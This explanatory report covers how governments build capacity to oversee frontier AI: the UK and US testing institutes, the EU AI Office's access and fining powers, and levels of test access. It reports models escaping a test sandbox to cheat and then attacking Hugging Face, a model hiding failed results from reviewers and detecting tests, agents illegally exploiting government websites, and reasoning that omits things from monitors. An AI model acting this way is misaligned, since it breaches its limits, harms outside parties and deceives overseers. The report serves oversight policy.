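# Regulatory capacity for AI: why governments fund and strengthen the bodies that oversee it

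## What regulatory capacity means and which bodies oversee AI

Regulatory capacity is what a public body needs to do its oversight work: legal powers, access to the thing it oversees, staff who understand it, equipment, money, and enough independence to report what it finds. The idea applies to any field. A food agency needs inspectors and laboratories as well as a food law, and a tax authority needs auditors to check what taxpayers declare.

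Regulatory capacity for AI became a pressing question in 2023, when the UK and the US each announced a public body to test the most capable AI models and the EU was completing its AI Act, which would need an office to enforce it. The UK body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three that can compel companies to act.

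The UK government's Office for AI commissioned an early study of the subject, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022), from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI. Researchers at the institute interviewed staff at regulators of different sizes and remits. The report defines "common capacity" as the mechanisms through which regulators coordinate, share knowledge and pool resources, but its findings cover regulatory capacity more broadly. The researchers found gaps in readiness across the regulatory system, inside individual organisations and among the participants in regulation. The obstacles that regulators had in common were limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination with one another, trouble with leadership and managing change, and tight resources. Interviewees did want someone to map the gaps in existing rules, but missing legal powers were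 not among the common obstacles, and a new statute alone would not have removed any of them.

### Powers on paper and the ability to use them

Regulators need technical expertise as well as legal powers. An official with the legal right to demand a company's test records may not be able to understand them, while a well-equipped laboratory without legal powers can examine only what companies agree to hand over. In *New rules* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute compared three established regulatory regimes and concluded that AI regulation in the UK needs independent institutions with both resources and statutory backing.

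Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, built the distinction into a scoring method. They divide a country's AI policy into 25 criteria, split each criterion into sub-criteria, and mark every sub-criterion from 1 to 5, citing the provision that supports the mark. Legal force is one sub-criterion. Binding primary legislation with broad reach and clear penalties earns a 5, so the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both get the top mark, while Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance gets a 2. "Resources and expertise" is a separate sub-criterion with its own scale:

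- **1:** the policy mentions no resources or expertise for the oversight body.
- **2:** the policy acknowledges the need but makes no concrete commitment.
- **3:** the policy provides some resources, too few for the mandate, and refers to expertise in general terms.
- **4:** the policy sets aside dedicated funding or a significant budget and requires specific technical, ethical and legal expertise.
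- **5:** the policy guarantees substantial, ring-fenced, long-term funding, requires high-level expertise, and includes plans to recruit, retain and train staff.

Nobody has yet published a score for any country on this scale. The method covers only documents, so a government could earn a 5 by promising money and posts, even if nobody had filled the posts. Resources and expertise also carry only 1/120 of the total weight by default, because they make up a quarter of the institutional capacity criterion, which is a sixth of one of five equally weighted categories. A country that rose from the bottom mark to the top on resources and expertise would gain about 0.03 points on a five-point total. A separate criterion, on whether a policy budgets realistically for money, people and technology, carries another thirtieth of the total weight. A country could therefore score well overall even if its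 oversight office had almost no staff, which is one reason Prabhakar and colleagues tell readers to look at the category results before the total.

A rougher comparison across countries suggests that the gap is common. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed the preparedness of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found most of the countries relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The writing group chose the sample for its own purposes and says it is not ranking countries, and a survey of public documents will miss any capacity that governments do not disclose. Still, the pattern is what one would expect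 if institutions are easier to found than to equip.

Regulators can also assess their own capacity. *The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool* offers them a workbook with a quick summary assessment and two more detailed ones that go through the stages and activities of regulation. Insiders know things that outsiders can't learn from policy documents, but they also have reasons to understate their capacity when asking for a bigger budget and to overstate it when defending their record.

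### Frontier models, evaluations and pre-deployment testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be ordinary today. For this reason, the World Internet Conference defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold. Lawmakers, however, often want a fixed threshold that companies can check their models against. South Korea's rules, for example, define a class of "high-performance" AI partly by whether training used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Such a threshold is clear, but models trained with the same amount of computation can differ in what they can do.

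An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute, for example, recently compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, with those of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. Governments can use such results to estimate how long they have between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open one, which cannot be recalled once released.

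Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. An unreleased model sits on its developer's own servers, so government testers can examine it only if the developer gives them access or the law requires it to. Once a company releases an open-weight model online, officials can download and test it like anyone else. The American centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, after the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the centre, records the assessment in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

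About eight months after its predecessor taskforce began work, the UK's AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, said in its third progress report that it had started testing models before release. The British and American institutes later carried out a joint pre-deployment test, which NIST announced. Both the UK testing and the joint test depended on the developers' consent.

### Regulators, testing institutes and existing regulators

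A regulator here means a public body that can compel firms to hand over information, change a product or pay a fine. For developers of frontier models, the clearest example is the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, the year the AI Act entered into force. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under them the Commission, working through the AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require changes and impose fines. Prabhakar and colleagues note that national institutions in the member states share the work of enforcing the Act, and that the system depends on coordination between them and on adequate capacity in each.

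AISI and CAISI are testing institutes that evaluate models and advise government. Neither can order a developer to do anything, though journalists and politicians often call them their countries' AI regulators. When AISI, the British institute, opened, the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* noted that it "is not a regulator and will not make government policy." AISI is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and it gets what it calls "priority access to top models" through partnership with the companies. NIST says that CAISI will establish voluntary agreements with developers, help industry write voluntary standards, and represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

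The two institutes, in the UK and the US, can test AI systems but lack the authority to act on what they find. For cars, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has both roles. It crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and prescribes national safety standards. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), contrasted this with AI, where companies have largely policed themselves.

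Companies may share more with a body that cannot fine them, and its researchers can publish tentative findings because they have no penalties to defend in court. But a developer can end or narrow its cooperation with such a body when a test becomes inconvenient.

Most public bodies that deal with AI are existing regulators of a sector or subject, such as medicines, finance or data protection, whose powers predate the current technology. The UK has relied on them most openly. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a strategy in which the government directed existing regulators to take a light-touch approach and to regulate how AI is used rather than the underlying technology. The US also has no comprehensive federal AI statute, so federal agencies apply existing laws, and the states supply many of the binding rules for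 particular uses.

These regulators have real powers within their own fields. A medicines regulator can keep an AI diagnostic tool off the market, and a data protection authority can penalise a company, including a model developer, for misusing personal records. But a general-purpose model may be able to help a novice write malware or plan the production of a pathogen before anyone has applied it in a particular sector. Neither medicines nor privacy regulators are responsible for checking for such abilities.

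Existing regulators also have the weaknesses that the Turing study described. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the study as finding that most regulators were "badly unprepared" for AI. The Alan Turing Institute used milder language, writing that many were at an early stage. Its interviews took place before the 2023 summit on AI safety and before chatbots were widely used.

### How AISI and CAISSI got their names

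Both institutes have changed names several times, which can confuse readers of older documents. The British one started in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and then became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which put the taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its mission, according to DSIT's *AI Safety Institute*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and its remit ranged from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control.

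In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* quoted the government as saying that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The change was narrower than that headline suggests, because the institute still lists among its tasks research on alignment and control, which aims to keep AI systems to their intended purposes and under human authority.

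The American institute's mission has changed more. *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) announced a body that would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", develop testing standards and help people authenticate AI-generated content. In June 2025 the Trump administration remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The new list of tasks dropped trust and content authentication, kept testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and added assessing foreign rivals' systems.

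In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By early November the centre had become CAISSI, probably because of the order. Its task list hardly changed, except that "SI" replaced "AI". The centre still writes technical guidance, including a draft on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with a model's help. NIST has invited comments on the draft until February 2027.

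In 2023 and again in 2025, both governments acted by announcement. No statute fixed what either institute was for, so a minister could redirect it without a vote. The AI Office's duties rest on EU legislation, which is much slower to alter. As of early December 2026 the three bodies compare as follows:

| | AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year founded | 2023 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Parent body | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the US Department of Commerce | European Commission |
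| Legal powers over developers | None | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines under the AI Act |
| Main task | Research and testing on serious risks from advanced AI | Voluntary testing and standards, with a focus on national security | Enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |

### From access to a published result

Overseeing a frontier model takes several steps, each of which depends on the ones before it. A public body first needs access to the model, either by law or with the developer's consent. It then needs a test that measures the relevant danger, people who can run the test and interpret the result, and money for salaries and computing power. No single body can cover every use of AI, so it also needs to share the work with existing regulators, contractors and institutes in other countries. Finally, it must be free to report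 its findings, including to people who don't welcome them.

A gap in one part of regulatory capacity can make the other parts ineffective, even if they are strong. The AI Office could hold every power in the AI Act and still learn little about a model if nobody on its staff knew how to test it. AISI's testers, however skilled, could learn nothing about an unreleased model if its developer declined to share it.

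## Why governments decided they could not rely on developers' own tests

Companies that build frontier models already test them before release. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article on EU enforcement for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the safeguards that OpenAI describes. They include pre-release tests, a network of "red teamers" who try to make models misbehave, and system cards, which describe a model and its test results. Officials in London, Washington and Brussels came to think that reading companies' documents was not enough, for reasons that apply even if no company lies.

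### Information and incentives

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. Its staff chose the training data, watched the model's abilities grow, and can run it without the safeguards that apply to customers. Officials see the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish. Economists call this an information asymmetry. A used-car dealer may know that an engine block is cracked when the buyer doesn't, so a careful buyer pays a mechanic to inspect the car first.

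The gap matters more because developers and the public don't always want the same thing. A developer gains revenue, and perhaps a lead over its rivals, by releasing a model, but much of the possible harm falls on people who never bought it, such as patients at a hospital that criminals attack with the model's help.

As an invented example, suppose a company expects to earn £100 million from releasing a model that has a 1% chance of doing £20 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is £200 million, twice the gain. But if the whole company is worth £5 billion, it can never pay more than that in compensation, so its own expected loss is only £50 million. The company can therefore expect to profit from the release even though, leaving aside the benefits to users, everyone else can expect to lose from it.

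The company in this example estimated the danger correctly and hid nothing. Its incentives also affect how hard it looks for danger, because another month of testing costs it sales, while people outside the company get most of the benefit of finding a flaw.

A government that cannot test an AI model itself has to rely on what the developer says about it. Officials can read the developer's report, but they will struggle to tell a thorough test from a weak one, or to notice which results the developer left out.

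This argument shows that someone outside the developer should check, but not that it must be the state. Private auditors could do part of the work, and the threat of lawsuits could make companies more careful. The case for a public body also depends on the claim that governments hold secret knowledge about weapons and hostile hackers that helps in designing tests. It further depends on the claim that governments need people who understand the results, because they have to act on them by warning hospitals or changing the law.

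### Britain's decision in 2023

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later said they told him that AI was improving faster and faster and would have large effects on the state, employment and national security. He added that the speed had surprised the companies themselves.

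The prime minister was therefore learning about the technology from the people who sold it, and his government had only begun to assemble a team that could check what they told him. Their surprise also suggested that even candid companies could miss things. In a speech that October, shortly before the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them to mark their own homework. The government launched the AI Safety Institute within days.

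### The gap in speed between AI and lawmaking

Sunak could create a testing team simply by announcing it, while passing a law takes years. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer and an adviser to Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, told The Star that she loses sleep over how slowly governments move compared with the technology.

The EU's experience suggests how large the gap is. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. Gao adds that the EU has since postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027. National governments were late too, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about the contact points that all were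 supposed to have set up by August 2025.

The British government has moved even more slowly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, two years later, the commentator oliritchie was still urging the party to keep that promise.

The models changed a great deal over the same period. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Two years passed between the AI Act's entry into force and the start of enforcement. In that time, task length would grow eightfold if it doubled every eight months, and about 28-fold if it doubled every five. These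 figures cover only one kind of ability, and they measure test performance rather than damage. Even so, rules written for current models will probably be applied to quite different ones.

Government testing can fill some of the gap before a law is passed. In April 2026 the ministers Kendall and Jarvis warned British business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. AISI had by then tested Anthropic's model Mythos and found it substantially more capable in cyber offence than any model it had tested before, as techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reported. The ministers could issue the warning without a new law, and they had evidence from their own staff as well as from the company.

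### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment in which the company was testing their hacking skills. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a flagship model, and the other was an unreleased experimental model. They were trying to cheat on the test, and they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping its test environment and attacking another company's live systems.

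Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, though it did not yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said the agent was its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

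More details came out slowly, and nearly all of them came from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives had to ask the company publicly for a fuller account, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that by the end of July the company had found that the models had affected more outside organisations than it first reported. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) added that there had been earlier signs of trouble.

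This is a plain case of information asymmetry. For five days the victim and the police had no suspect, while another company held the evidence that would identify one. But OpenAI may not have known either. The breakout happened between 11 and 13 July. According to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, unnamed people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face's post. If they are right, the usual argument needs amending, because developers can miss an important fact about their own models despite having the best access to such facts.

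European politicians were especially unhappy about how they found out. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", Gao reported. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Office could not yet have compelled OpenAI to answer in July, because its enforcement powers took effect twelve days after the company's announcement. They include the power to order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

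In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked which reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether those requirements were adequate, and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

The incident suggests most strongly that governments need to hear about serious incidents quickly, and need staff who can judge whether the company's explanation is complete. It gives less support to testing models only shortly before release. That might have come too late, because the incident happened during a developer's internal test and one of the models had never been released. Conversations with officials did not prevent it either. OpenAI had released its latest models after weeks of discussing misuse with the US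 government, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), but misuse by customers is a different danger from a model's own behaviour in the laboratory.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

Four months later, AISI gave the British government a much broader warning. On 29 November 2026, its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, described the risks of letting AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Researchers call the end point of this process, in which AI improves itself with no human involved, recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the directors wrote that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months".

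*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes more of the letter. The directors said there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. As AI takes over more of the research, progress could speed up just as people become less able to monitor it.

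They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that on the current course AI could gain abilities faster than people can learn to oversee and control it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, which it published with the letter, says that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation of AI research will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

Some of the evidence came from the developers themselves. OpenAI valued the work its research agents did in September at about twice its researchers' pay, not counting shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Only the companies can produce such figures, so the best-equipped testing institute in the world still relied on what developers told it about one of the letter's central questions.

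Faisal reports other evidence from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, in which the model hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, which would make anyone's tests less reliable, including the government's.

Burnham made the letter public on 30 November and quoted its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he also took or promised several steps:

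- He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair himself.
- He spoke to Amodei and Hassabis about what their own research was showing, and planned to speak to Altman.
- He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them independent evaluations by AISI, which had just received a share of new money in the Budget.
- He proposed four "guardrails" for an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and use of AI for the public good.

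The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services and some of their suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The subject had become urgent after a recent cyber-attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which officials suspected had been carried out with the help of AI.

None of these steps requires a developer to hand over a model or report the results of its own tests. Burnham accepted AISI's warning that developers may lose control of their systems, and first responded by asking those developers to cooperate. He may still legislate, but for now British officials have no power to require openness or independent checks, two of the four guardrails, and can only request them.

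### When the experts are already in place

The US government has specialists in cryptography before it needs them. In 2016, NIST opened a public competition to choose the American standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. Cryptographers from around the world submitted designs and tried to break one another's. Two of the first three standards use lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions.

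An invented example shows why that expertise matters. Suppose an AI company announced that its model had found a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a problem of size *n*, the running time would grow like 2 raised to a fixed power of log *n*. Encryption is normally secure because the running time of attacks grows much faster, like 2 raised to a multiple of *n*. A non-specialist could easily conclude that the new standards had failed.

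A cryptographer would first ask whether the algorithm works on the lattice problems the standards use, because an attack on one kind of lattice may be useless against another.

NIST could immediately ask its own staff, and outside experts who had spent years attacking the designs, what the company's result meant. A government without such people would have to wait for the company to explain it. NIST would also have an interest in defending the standards it chose, which is a good reason to seek outside opinions as well.

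The comparison with Hugging Face is limited because a company that published such an algorithm with its proof would give outsiders the evidence, and because a mathematical claim is easier to settle than a claim that a model is safe. Still, officials in the example would have both expertise and evidence, whereas in July they had very little of the evidence.

### The case for self-policing

By contrast, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading companies in September 2026 to undertake "tremendous self-policing" as part of a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported.

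There is a serious argument for relying on developers' own tests. Developers have access to their models from the first day of training, employ the engineers who built them, and have more computing power than any government laboratory. They can test early and often, while outsiders test what the company gives them. Government testing can also lead to accidents. AISI reported that a model attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July.

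Companies also have reasons to behave well, because customers and investors dislike scandals, and companies sometimes report their own failures. OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the July breach. In October, Anthropic disclosed that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026, *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*).

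The argument is probably right about technical skill, since a government is unlikely to test an OpenAI model better than OpenAI can. But if Reuters's sources are correct, OpenAI's skill didn't ensure that it noticed the breach. A second set of testers can be useful without being better than the first, because they have different incentives and may look in different places. Some insiders also distrust the companies' judgement. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City lawmakers that developers don't know how to stop AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). He called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes". He is one former employee, but AISI's directors said much the same about the lack of reliable methods.

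The pact's more basic weakness is that the administration has not said, according to ABC News, how it will monitor whether companies carry it out. Voluntary promises can work when someone can check whether companies keep them. Without monitoring, the government cannot tell a company that polices itself carefully from one that only claims to, even though the careful company spends more.

In practice, the administration has not left everything to the companies. Claims Journal reported that officials considered limiting foreign access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but decided against it after the company added safeguards. Such informal pressure can be quick and effective, but someone in government has to judge whether the new safeguards are good enough. A testing institute is supposed to supply that expertise.

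### The fear that regulators will slow innovation

Other critics worry more about how governments use their power than about who tests best. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that societies have greeted new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, with wonder, then fear, then hasty legislation. He argues that regulators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge needed to write good technology-specific rules, and that large companies shape such rules to suit themselves (regulatory capture). He adds that procedures make rules so hard to update that they "ossify" while the technology moves on, and that early rules may lock in early designs and discourage experiments. He would rather rely on general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence, which judges adapt case by case.

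The EU's delays give some support to the point about slow rules, and there are signs of the closeness between industry and government that worries him. In her September letter, Onwurah called it "a clear conflict of interest" that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI.

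But Dickinson's argument is mainly about new rules, and a testing institute doesn't make rules. His point about knowledge can even support public testing, because officials who know little about a technology will write worse rules. Agencies without enough expertise must also turn to experts in the regulated industry for guidance, as one of the scholars he cites observes, and this dependence makes capture easier.

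Courts applying general law also need facts. A court can award damages for a break-in only if the victim can find out who did it, and Hugging Face could not do that until OpenAI came forward. Courts also act mostly after the damage is done, which is reasonable for a defective toaster but works poorly when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

The fear of slowing innovation still limits what governments should ask for. Every week of testing before a release delays something useful, and a slow or incompetent test adds delay without making anyone safer. Releases can still be delayed when governments rely on companies, as OpenAI's weeks of talks with American officials show. A capable tester could shorten such delays by giving officials a result to discuss.

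Dhar and Sedoc take a middle position, based on several years of building a system of AI agents that values companies' shares. They think the technology itself practically cannot provide hard guarantees, so they want both legislation and company self-monitoring, with rules on how people use AI and on the consequences. That doubt also applies to government testing, because although a test can find a dangerous ability, no finite set of tests can prove that a model has none.

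Realistically, public testing can catch only some of what developers miss and give ministers an opinion from people who don't profit from a release, and testers need the model to do either. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The institute had the staff and equipment to test the model, but no legal right to demand it.

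## How governments get access to AI models

A developer that agrees to let a government test its model still has to decide how much access to give. It might offer ordinary customer accounts or let officials work on the same internal systems as its own researchers. Testers with customer accounts can miss dangers that testers with deeper access would find.

### What testers can learn at each level of access

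At the shallowest level of access, testers use the public product as any customer could. They learn what an ordinary criminal could get from the model today. They learn much less about what the model is able to do, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add separate filters that block some questions and answers. If a model refuses 98 of 100 hacking tasks and completes one of the other two, the testers can't tell whether it would have failed the 98 or solved most of them.

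Testing the public product also comes too late to affect the release. With early access, testers use a similar interface days or weeks before customers do, so the developer can still fix a flaw, strengthen a filter or postpone the launch. But developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so customers may get a different version from the one officials tested. Testers therefore need to know which version they have and what changed afterwards.

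Developers can also supply a version without safeguards, with the filters switched off and the refusal training removed or skipped. In the example above, this version might solve 60 of the 100 tasks, while an ordinary user can get only one solved. The testers would then know that an attacker who found a way around the safeguards could get the other 59 solved too.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full reasoning can help testers see why a model failed a task, such as whether it lacked the knowledge or suspected a test and held back. But models can leave things out of their written reasoning, so innocent-looking reasoning doesn't prove good behaviour. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The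 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

If testers can train the model further, they can look for abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. They train it on worked examples of a task, then test it again. A large improvement after a little training suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Ordinary customers usually can't train a closed model freely, but anyone with enough computing power can train an open-weight one, and so could thieves who stole a closed one. Developers can let officials train a model on the company's servers without handing over a copy.

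A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour. Testers who have the weights can observe and alter the model's internal calculations. They can also search for failures more efficiently. Through an ordinary interface, testers have to keep guessing which wording might get past a refusal. If they have the weights, they can calculate a gradient, which estimates how a small change to each part of the prompt would alter the probability of a forbidden answer, and try the most promising changes first.

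Stephen Casper and colleagues argued for this deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). In black-box testing, auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper argued that this can mislead auditors and does little to help them find the cause of a failure. It also called for auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. The paper was about much weaker models than today's, but its argument matters more now that models often suspect they are being tested.

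Models that a developer uses only inside the company are the hardest to get access to. Outsiders have no product to try and may not know the models exist, so they depend on the developer to tell them. These models can still do damage outside the company, as an unreleased OpenAI model did at Hugging Face in July.

The timing of access is separate from its depth. Testers who receive a model's weights a month after launch may learn a great deal, but too late to prevent the release. A week of early access through a basic interface might let them prevent it, though they would have less evidence for doing so.

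### The EU's power to demand access

Before August 2026, the EU also depended on what access companies offered. When Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of hacking, caused alarm, the company offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

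*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out one of the powers that took effect on 2 August. Officials can request the technical documentation that developers must keep, plus any other information needed to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

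*Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives examples such as biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand access through an application programming interface (API), which lets testers send requests to a model automatically, or through other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

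The Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. Officials can demand:

- access through an API
- internal access, up to and beyond the levels that the developer gives its own employees
- the source code and the model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it.

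The list does not explicitly include a version of the model without safeguards or the right to train the model further, but employee-level access should usually include both. Developers also may not impose technical limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a model's developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can avoid such a request by offering its own commitments, which the Commission can then make binding.

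Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine developers for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a requested measure.

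The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the underlying rules. If it were much lower, a developer that expected a test to reveal a serious breach would do better to refuse the test. But 3% of annual turnover is only about eleven days of sales, and a company in a close race with its rivals might willingly pay that for a delay. Before fining a company, the Commission must also send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the Court of Justice.

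Losing the European market is probably a stronger threat than a fine. In urgent cases, the European Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the EU AI Act protects.

### The first requests for information

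The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The request was titled "Simple request for information", which he thought understated its difficulty. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

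Virkkunen described the requests to the news site Euractiv that week. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked developers how they stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission did not send these questions to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

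The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but many had published few details or nothing. The Commission wrote to those that had not published the required form or had not answered its informal questions. According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

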